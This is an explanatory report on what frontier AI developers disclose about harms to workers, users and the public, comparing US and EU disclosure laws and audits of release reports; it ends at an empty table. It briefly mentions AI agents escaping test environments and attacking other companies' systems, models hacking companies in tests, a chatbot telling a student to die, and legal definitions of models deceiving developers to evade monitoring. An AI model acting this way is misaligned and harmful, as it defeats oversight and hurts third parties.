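# What frontier AI developers disclose about harms to workers, the public and other third parties

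## Third parties, the harms they bear and the reports companies publish

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They usually release a new model with a report on its tests and safeguards. A dozen companies have written policies for severe risks, and a developer that sells shares to the public must describe its risks to investors. AI systems also harm people outside these companies, including some who have never used the product. Someone who is harmed might read the developer's reports to find out whether the company knew of the danger and what it did about it. How much they would learn depends a great deal on the kind of harm.

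In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) looked for both kinds of harm in the annual reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Reports from before and after the Gemini incident included a warning about that general type of risk, but none had a passage that matched the harm to the Turkish outlets. Even the Gemini match is weak evidence of disclosure, because the researchers counted any passage on the same type of risk, whether or not it described the event.

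### Who counts as a third party

Third-party harm is harm that building or using an AI system causes to people other than the developer, its investors and its regulators. This broad definition includes chatbot users and the people companies pay to label training data, but not all researchers agree that these two groups count as third parties.

Some researchers define third parties as those who had no direct contact with the system. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 publicly reported incidents by whether the harmed party had dealt with the system directly and on purpose. This separated users and the system's creators from everyone else, such as the unknowing subject of a deepfake or a magazine whose editors receive a flood of machine-written submissions. *What Comes After Harm* (2025), a study of how people and institutions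 responded to 1,060 incidents, likewise separates "affected users" from "affected non-users". Economists draw a similar line using the idea of an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists environmental costs among AI's externalities, along with the resources people spend to detect and appeal discriminatory decisions. On a strict reading of either approach, a user who accepted the terms of service and a worker who accepted a wage are not third parties.

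There are reasons not to count users as third parties. People who choose a technology normally take on some of its risk along with its benefits. Li and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for generative AI, because those who choose it take little risk while others bear most of the harm. Their argument depends on distinguishing users from everyone else. Users can also complain, sue or stop using the product.

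But a contract or a job covers only part of what can go wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an essay has not agreed to be told that they should die, and their parents have not agreed to anything. A content moderator's wage pays for hours of work, but it is debatable whether it also pays for lasting distress. EFRAG's *ESRS 1* (2026), the European Union's general standard for sustainability reports, defines affected stakeholders broadly, as people whose interests a company's activities affect or could affect. Its typical categories include the company's own workers, workers at its suppliers, nearby communities, and consumers and end-users.

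Counts of third-party harm depend on who qualifies as a third party. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined harmed people who had not interacted with the system. They note that in an earlier study of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, the great majority harmed the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI lending itself to deliberate abuse, which they identified as a cause in 198 of their 499 cases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found harm to users in 35% of the cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. It found harm to the public, meaning people going about ordinary civic life with no way to opt out, in 39%, and harm to vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap, so a definition of third parties that leaves out users would exclude some of the cases in the 35%, but not all of them.

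### The affected groups

An affected group is a set of people who bear third-party harm. Some of these groups are closely connected to AI development. Data workers label, write, rate or moderate the material that developers use to train and run their systems, often while working for a supplier. Residents near data centers live with the demand for power and water and the other local effects of a very large industrial building. Anthropic alone plans to spend $518 billion on data centers and chips in the coming years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

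Databases of AI incidents contain few cases involving either group. Li and colleagues traced harm to the resource demands of generative AI in only 3 of their 499 cases. They give two reasons to distrust such low numbers. The databases record single events, so harm that builds up over months or years rarely enters them. Companies also have little incentive, and often no duty, to report problems that arise while they gather data and build a model.

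People who lose work have the same difficulty. A reporter can write up an incident in which a publisher replaces an illustrator with an image generator, and Li and colleagues found such cases. A slow fall in hiring is harder to report because it has no specific date and no single party responsible. Developers do acknowledge possible job losses in general terms. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes a passage in which Anthropic expects disruption "similar to what has happened with previous technologies but greater in magnitude".

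Users in crisis are people who turn to a chatbot while suicidal, delusional or otherwise in serious distress. Their families bear the harm too. The harm happens in private conversations that the developer may be able to examine but outsiders usually cannot, so the developer's own figures matter more for this group than for most.

People depicted in fake sexual images have typically never used the tool that made the images. Li and colleagues found that such images accounted for most of the incidents they examined that combined psychological harm with malicious use. Where they could identify the "nudification" tool, its makers had built it on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. This complicates disclosure because a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no record of how people use it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say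 that such harm is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

The newest group is people and organizations whose computer systems AI agents enter. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps with little supervision. The Los Angeles Times describes tests in which models skirted their instructions, hacked companies and broke into government websites. Anthropic lists unwanted access to third-party systems among its risks, according to the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The owner of such a system may learn of the intrusion only when the developer reports it.

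### The documents and their readers

A member of one of these groups might look for information about harms in five main kinds of document. All are first-party reports, which a developer writes about its own models or conduct.

| Document | Author | Intended readers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer, when it releases a model | Customers, software developers, safety researchers, regulators | To describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards |
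| Frontier safety framework | The developer, as a standing policy | Governments, other developers, the public | To explain how the developer will find and limit severe risks from its most capable models |
| Risk report | The developer, at intervals | The public, with some passages removed, and outside reviewers | To assess the severe risks of the developer's models as they stand |
| Incident notice | The developer, after a serious incident | A regulator or other authority | To report an event that a law or code obliges the developer to report |
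| Prospectus | A company that offers its shares for sale | Investors, and the SEC in the United States | To describe the company, its finances and its risks to buyers |

Risk reports are the most recent addition. Anthropic introduced them in version 3.0 of its safety framework and committed to publishing one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has separate sections on what the company may redact and on external review. Incident notices are the least accessible. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but does not require them to inform the public.

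None of the five has affected groups as its main audience. *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, civil society groups and academics, rates how much various readers use each type of corporate report. Its closest category to affected people is civil society and labor. It rates these groups as primary readers of sustainability reports and voluntary reports on responsible AI. Their use of system cards and SEC filings is rated one step lower, and their use of incident reports is rated as limited. The ratings are a general judgment and do not cover safety frameworks or risk reports separately, but they fit the way companies write these documents. For example, risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*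 (2026) describes these factors as "the things that could hurt potential shareholders' investments".

The word "risk" means different things in different documents. In a system card it usually means a danger the model poses to the world, while in a prospectus it means a danger to the company's prospects. Harm to outsiders matters in a prospectus to the extent that it creates such a danger. Partnership on AI distinguishes the two meanings by using "impacts" for effects on people, society and the environment and "risks" for effects on the company's finances.

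### Three tests of what a company must disclose

Companies decide what to include in formal reports by asking whether the information is material, meaning important enough to the people who will use the report. Under financial materiality, a company must disclose information that would matter to an investor's decision. Under impact materiality, it must disclose information about significant effects on people or the environment. Double materiality requires it to disclose information that meets either test.

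There is a strong case that the Turkish news outlets' loss of traffic meets the test for impact materiality, but a weak case that it meets the test for financial materiality. EFRAG's standard has companies judge an actual harm by its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be undone. A loss of 60–80% of traffic is serious for an outlet that depends on advertising, and the damage to press freedom extends to its readers. Google could restore the traffic, but that would not bring back an outlet that had closed in the meantime. The financial case is weak because Alphabet is so large that an investor would have little reason to care about traffic to a group of Turkish news sites. Under the European standard, an impact can be material whether or not it affects the company's finances.

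The omission from Alphabet's filings is consistent with this reading but does not prove it. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what each incident cost them, so they cannot rule out that a company left out something investors would have wanted to know. A fact can also pass only the financial test. For example, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, which is important to shareholders but harms nobody outside the company.

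Defenders of the financial test reply that the gap closes with time, because harm to others eventually leads to fines, lawsuits or lost customers for the company. This is plausible when a chatbot tells a student to die, because the student is identifiable, the words are on record, and a court or a newspaper can connect them to the product. It is less plausible when many people each suffer a small harm, or when those harmed cannot show which company caused it.

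### From model cards to safety frameworks

The model card, the predecessor of the system card, was intended partly for people harmed by AI. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record. Developers would break down test results by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned about errors that came to light only after companies had put systems to use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. The intended readers included "impacted individuals", who could use a card to pursue remedies. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the accompanying data documentation to state what instructions and pay the annotators had received.

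From 2023 the leading developers turned their attention to catastrophic risk. Frontier AI laws define this as a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, though their thresholds differ. That September Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Sixteen companies promised similar policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. The threats these policies most often address are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But Cohere lists child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, and NVIDIA includes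 large-scale unlawful discrimination.

An engineered pandemic would also harm a great many third parties, but these policies no longer center on harm that is already happening to particular groups. Proposals for reporting moved the same way. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report deaths, serious injuries and environmental harm, but only to governments, independent experts and other developers that share information in return. It limited the recipients because some of the material could help an attacker and recipients would have to keep it secure. That is a strong reason to restrict details of biological capabilities but a weaker one to restrict a count of injuries.

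Bengio and colleagues made a comparable choice for the 2026 edition of their report, for which more than 30 countries and international organizations supply expert advisers. They narrowed it to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, which still included effects on jobs and fake intimate images, and left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, all of which the 2025 edition had covered. They argue that evidence on frontier risks is especially uncertain and that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, can cover the rest. In academic research, *Whose Safety* (2026), a study of 2,182 AI safety papers, found that their abstracts describe what a model does, such as producing a bad output or yielding to an attack, rather than whom it affects. None of the abstracts named Black communities, and few dealt with catastrophic harm either.

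GovAI, a research center on AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all build on the companies' frameworks.

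## What disclosure laws for frontier AI require

California's and New York's laws take both their format and their subject, catastrophic risk, from the companies' frameworks, and they require developers to disclose little about any other harm. The EU AI Act covers many more harms, including a single death, but most of what developers report under it goes to a regulator and is not made public. Laws with other purposes, on companion chatbots and very large online services, cover some of the rest.

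### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. It was a compromise, coming a year after he vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits, a "kill switch" and clearer liability for harm. SB 53 requires transparency instead, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have extra duties.

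Almost all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The enacted text, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

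- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

CalMatters describes the deaths, the weapons and the billion dollars as alternatives, but the statute requires both harm on that scale and a specified kind of conduct, such as help with weapons. If a building collapsed on a thousand people because a model gave bad engineering advice, the event would probably fall outside the definition. The size of the threshold was a political choice. In an earlier draft it was more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

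SB 53 requires developers to report four types of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, so the thresholds above apply. The next two require only one death or bodily injury, resulting either from unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or from the developer losing control of the model. The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

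The statute doesn't define loss of control, so a bereaved family's lawyer might argue that the term covers a chatbot that encouraged a suicide against its developer's instructions. But the neighboring clauses deal with stolen weights and models that deceive their developers, which suggests that the legislature meant something else. California also treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime, and the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't list it.

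Under SB 53, large developers must publish a frontier safety framework, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A developer could meet all these requirements without mentioning suicide, sexual images, data workers or pollution.

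The ban on false statements has similar limits. A developer may not materially mislead people about catastrophic risk, and a large developer may not materially mislead them about whether it follows its framework. A misleading claim about how a chatbot treats distressed users would be illegal only if it violated another law, such as a consumer protection law. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

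Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so a user who describes a suicide plan to a chatbot does not trigger it. Large developers must also send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

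The reporting form requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require information about who was hurt. Members of the public can use the same system to report only events that meet the definition. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review those from the public.

California's public records law does not apply to incident reports because, according to the legislature, releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Shortly before the disclosure law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that state officials may share the reports with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals. Only a few companies are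 large enough to have to file, so the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep them anonymous.

The whistleblower rules cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that California's general labor law also protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of a statute. Neither protection gives a content moderator at an overseas supplier a way to report dangerous working conditions.

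### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill adopts California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The two laws differ mainly in timing and enforcement.

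| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
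| State's yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York also exempts incident reports from its public records law. Its attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report, but the act gives injured people no right to sue. The new office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it occurs. New York could therefore publish more about individual incidents without a new statute, but only if they are critical safety incidents.

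Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, most of which takes effect in January 2028. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, and the developers must publish redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors will check whether a developer follows its safety framework, so they will have no particular reason to examine harms that the framework leaves out. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three states' laws as a national standard in effect, because they apply to developers based anywhere whose models people in those states can use, which would mean that most of the country now has the same gaps.

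### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU defines a serious incident by the kind of harm and sets no minimum number of victims. In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) lists the four outcomes that count when an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to them, directly or indirectly:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
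- a violation of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the guidance interprets serious harm to health as a life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, a need for hospital care, or medical treatment to prevent any of these. A suicide attempt that put someone in hospital would meet this definition. A content moderator's distress might not, unless it led to such treatment. The distress would also have to result from an incident or malfunction of an AI system rather than from the work itself.

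Article 73 of the Act sets reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that employers use to select job applicants. Article 55 sets separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the category for frontier models. The draft guidance addresses only Article 73, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so frontier developers have less help in applying the definition. Another firm, DLA Piper (2025), reports that industry has broadly criticized many of the terms as undefined or vague.

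Frontier developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Kodama and Chen note that Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies in other ways. The Act's safety duties begin at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

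Signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to the European AI Office within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment within 15. They must send updates at least every 4 weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and third parties a way to report them. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must include, such as the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events and the root cause. California's form does not require developers to identify the people harmed.

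The Code is narrower on the risks that a developer must assess before anything goes wrong. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which has no equivalent in SB 53, could cover some of the ways a model influences large numbers of users. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from non-consensual intimate images. But each developer decides whether such a risk is systemic for its own model, and can leave it out of the full assessment if it decides the risk is not.

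Little of this reaches the public. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as" necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The Code does not require them to publish incident reports, and the Act's confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive them. A bereaved family in Europe therefore has no right under these rules to see what the developer wrote about a relative's death. Public summaries might make companies less candid, but the Commission has tried to reduce that problem by stating in its guidance on high-risk systems that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

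### Laws on companion chatbots and very large online services

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, is unusual in requiring disclosure about one affected group, users in crisis. It applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company markets it, the definition may well cover general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

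The operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of the protocol on its website. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The office must post data from the reports on its website. People who suffer an injury because an operator violated the law can sue, which they cannot do under the RAISE Act.

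These reports will regularly give the public a number about a harm to users, but it will be hard to interpret. An operator's referrals might rise because more of its users were in distress, because it had more users, or because it had become better at noticing distress. An operator that detects distress poorly could report a reassuringly low number. Operators do not have to report how many users died or were injured, or what happened after a referral.

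The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated and that about 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function each month. The extra duties that come with the designation apply from January 2027. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the risks OpenAI must assess include illegal content and harm to minors, to users' physical and mental well-being and to fundamental rights.

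It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that most people use the chat interface, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. Whether chat is covered matters for users in crisis, who are more likely to confide in a chatbot than in a search tool.

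The Digital Services Act leads to publication, but slowly. An outside auditor examines each service every year. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the service must publish it along with its risk assessment, though it may remove confidential information. The first services the Commission designated, in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, the first reports on ChatGPT would appear in the spring of 2028.

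Outside researchers may learn about these risks sooner, because approved researchers can request data from a designated service to study them. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take clicks away from news sites. The Act requires a service to assess risks to media pluralism. The Turkish news outlets suffered a similar harm, which was missing from Alphabet's annual reports.

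### The US federal testing framework

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). California and New York would each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule were at least as strict.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Mondaq says the order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model within the framework. The order states that it does not require licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it creates a licensing system in practice. The Information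 reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were still withholding information about the framework in early November. On that evidence, the framework gives the public neither test results nor an account of how the testing works.

### Six harms under the laws

Suppose one company is a large frontier developer in the United States, has signed the EU Code, and runs a chatbot that falls under both SB 243 and the Digital Services Act. Suppose also that each harm occurs everywhere the laws apply, that the company knows about it, and that all the duties in those laws have taken effect. The table leaves out the federal framework, which creates no duty to report any of the six harms.

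| Harm | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | SB 243 | Digital Services Act | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One suicide after chatbot use | No report | Report to the AI Office within 10 days, if the chatbot contributed | No report of the death; yearly count of crisis referrals to the Office of Suicide Prevention | No report of the death; yearly assessment of risks to well-being for the Commission | The referral count and an edited risk assessment |
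| Sixty separate suicides | No report | A report on each death, on the same condition | Same as for one suicide | Same as for one suicide | Same as for one suicide |
| Sixty deaths in one event | Report to both states, if the model's conduct is on the statutory list | Report to the AI Office within 10 days, if the AI system contributed | No report | No report of the event; possibly part of the assessment of public security | Anonymized yearly totals, if the states received reports |
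| Mass sexual deepfakes | No report | Probably a report to the AI Office within 15 days | No report | Assessment of illegal content, if the designation covers the image tool | An edited risk assessment, on the same condition |
| Air pollution from a data center | No report | No report | No report | No report | Nothing |
| Ten thousand lost jobs | No report | No report | No report | No report | Nothing |

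The two rows with sixty deaths differ because SB 53 and the RAISE Act count victims within a single incident. Sixty deaths on different days after separate conversations are sixty incidents, each far below the threshold. Even if the laws added the deaths together, they would count only if the chatbot's conduct were on the list. The EU's AI Office would receive a report on each death and could notice a pattern. The public would see the same two documents as after a single suicide, and neither has to include the number of deaths.

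Making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent is likely to count as a serious incident in the EU because it will usually break data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The American frontier AI laws don't apply, no matter how many people the images depict, because their thresholds include only deaths, injuries and property losses.

The EU definition includes harm to the environment, but only if it results from an incident or malfunction of an AI system. It doesn't cover the exhaust that residents breathe from a data center's gas turbines, because the turbines pollute during normal operation. The AI Act requires developers to record the known or estimated energy consumption of their models in technical documentation, which they give to regulators on request. Residents may find more information in local air permits. SB 53 prevents cities and counties from making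 their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't stop them from requiring information about pollution.

If each of the ten thousand workers had earned $100,000 a year, they would lose about $1 billion in annual wages, roughly the amount in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law still wouldn't apply, because a series of decisions by employers is not a single incident and replacing workers is not among the conduct it lists. Large employers in the United States must usually give notice of mass layoffs, but the company whose model made the layoffs possible has no such duty.

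### High thresholds and scattered harm

There are good reasons to set a high threshold for incident reports. A company that faces a penalty of $1 million needs to know which events it must report, and broad terms are hard to define precisely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. A narrow law is also easier to pass and leaves companies room to experiment, as the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues in its case for SB 53.

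A low threshold could also leave a regulator with too many reports that mean little. About 10 in every 100,000 people in the EU die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 16,000 of ChatGPT's 159 million search users there would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI would never hear about most of these deaths, and in many of the cases it did hear about, nobody could tell whether the chatbot had contributed. The EU asks for a report only when the system led to the death, which reduces the number of reports but means the developer is the first to decide whether its own system was responsible.

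These arguments support a high threshold for urgent reports about individual events, but they are much weaker as reasons to collect nothing about harm that falls on many people separately. The regulator doesn't need to know within 72 hours about each death that a chatbot contributed to, but it does need some way to find out that there have been sixty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't provide one, because their thresholds apply to single incidents. Developers therefore don't have to report harm spread across many smaller incidents, however large the total.

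The Reason Foundation also praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. That argument better supports requiring reports of suicides and sexual deepfakes, which have already happened, than reports of mass deaths from an AI-assisted weapon. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to give lawmakers evidence about the risks for later policy, because AI changes so fast that they risk acting too early or too late. But a reporting rule can produce evidence only about events that companies must report. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

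The threshold has already proved too high to cover some events close to the law's subject. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. CalMatters reports that advocates of tighter regulation want a lower threshold that would cover more incidents like these. The state's November recommendations, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting. Newsom had specifically asked for advice on including loss of control. That change would help the owners of hacked systems but not people harmed by a model that is under control and working as usual.

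Periodic counts avoid much of the difficulty with thresholds. SB 243 requires a company to count an event it can observe in its own system and report the total once a year. The company doesn't have to decide whether its chatbot caused a particular death, or report anything within hours. A law could require similar totals for reports of sexual deepfakes or complaints from users' families. Such a law would need common definitions, because otherwise a company that counted more carefully than its rivals would look worse.

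## What audits of developers' reports have counted

The law lets developers decide what to publish about most third-party harms. Several groups of researchers have counted what these documents contain, and found that developers write most about offensive or dangerous content and least about the data workers who help make the models. Many release reports in 2022 covered energy use and emissions in some detail, but few did by 2025. The researchers had no separate categories for users in crisis or people who lose work, so the counts are of little use for judging what developers disclose about them.

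### How researchers scored 186 release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed count. Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected the documents that more than 50 developers had published when releasing 186 models, the earliest from 2018. They counted all the documents from one release, such as a system card, a technical report and a blog post, as a single report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI account for 44 of the 186 models, so the overall results mostly describe other developers, including universities and small companies. The researchers also collected 248 sources that appeared after a model's release, such as academic papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these sources on their own.

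The researchers scored every release report on seven dimensions:

- sensitive content, such as hate speech, targeted violence and culturally offensive images
- bias and stereotypes in what the model produces
- disparate performance, meaning that the model works worse for some groups of people than for others
- privacy, including whether the model can leak personal data from its training material
- environmental cost
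- financial cost
- data and moderation labor, meaning the pay, working conditions and well-being of data workers

Financial cost here means the expense of building and running the model, so it isn't a third-party harm. The other six matter to at least one affected group.

The list comes from an earlier classification of AI's social effects, which also had a second level for effects on people and society, such as inequality and changes in employment. Reuel and colleagues left that level out because those effects depend on how people use a model, and a developer can't measure them by testing the model alone. Their reason is sound, but the omission means a developer could publish a thorough study of job losses and score nothing for it.

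Scores run from 0 to 3. A report that doesn't mention bias gets 0 for that dimension, and one that only states that the developer checks for bias gets 1. A report that gives the model's result on a named test gets 2. To get 3, it must also explain the test well enough for a reader to interpret the result. The rules for environmental cost are slightly different. A report can get 1 for listing the type of chip and the training time, because a reader could use them to estimate the energy used.

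The scores therefore measure how much a developer explained rather than how well its model behaved, so a developer that documented severe bias in full would get a 3. Reuel and colleagues did not judge the quality of the tests, and a score of 1 may reflect a single sentence with no measurement behind it. The scoring seems reliable, since two people who scored the same item independently gave it the same score 85% of the time.

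### What the reports leave out

More than half of the reports contained no information on any given dimension except sensitive content. The yearly averages below combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores, weighted by the number of models, and cover 17 models from 2022 and 47 from the first three quarters of 2025.

| Dimension | Reports with nothing on it | Average score, all years | Average, 2022 | Average, 2025 |
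|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labor | 92% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

The reports mentioned data workers least, by a wide margin. Only 15 of the 186 reports mentioned their labor at all, and none of the 33 reports from the second and third quarters of 2025 did. The inventors of the model card wanted the documentation of training data to state what annotators earned, but seven years later a typical release report did not include this information.

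Frontier developers differ a good deal from one another. The next table gives their average scores for the six dimensions that concern third parties.

| Developer | Reports | Sensitive content | Bias | Disparate performance | Privacy | Environmental cost | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
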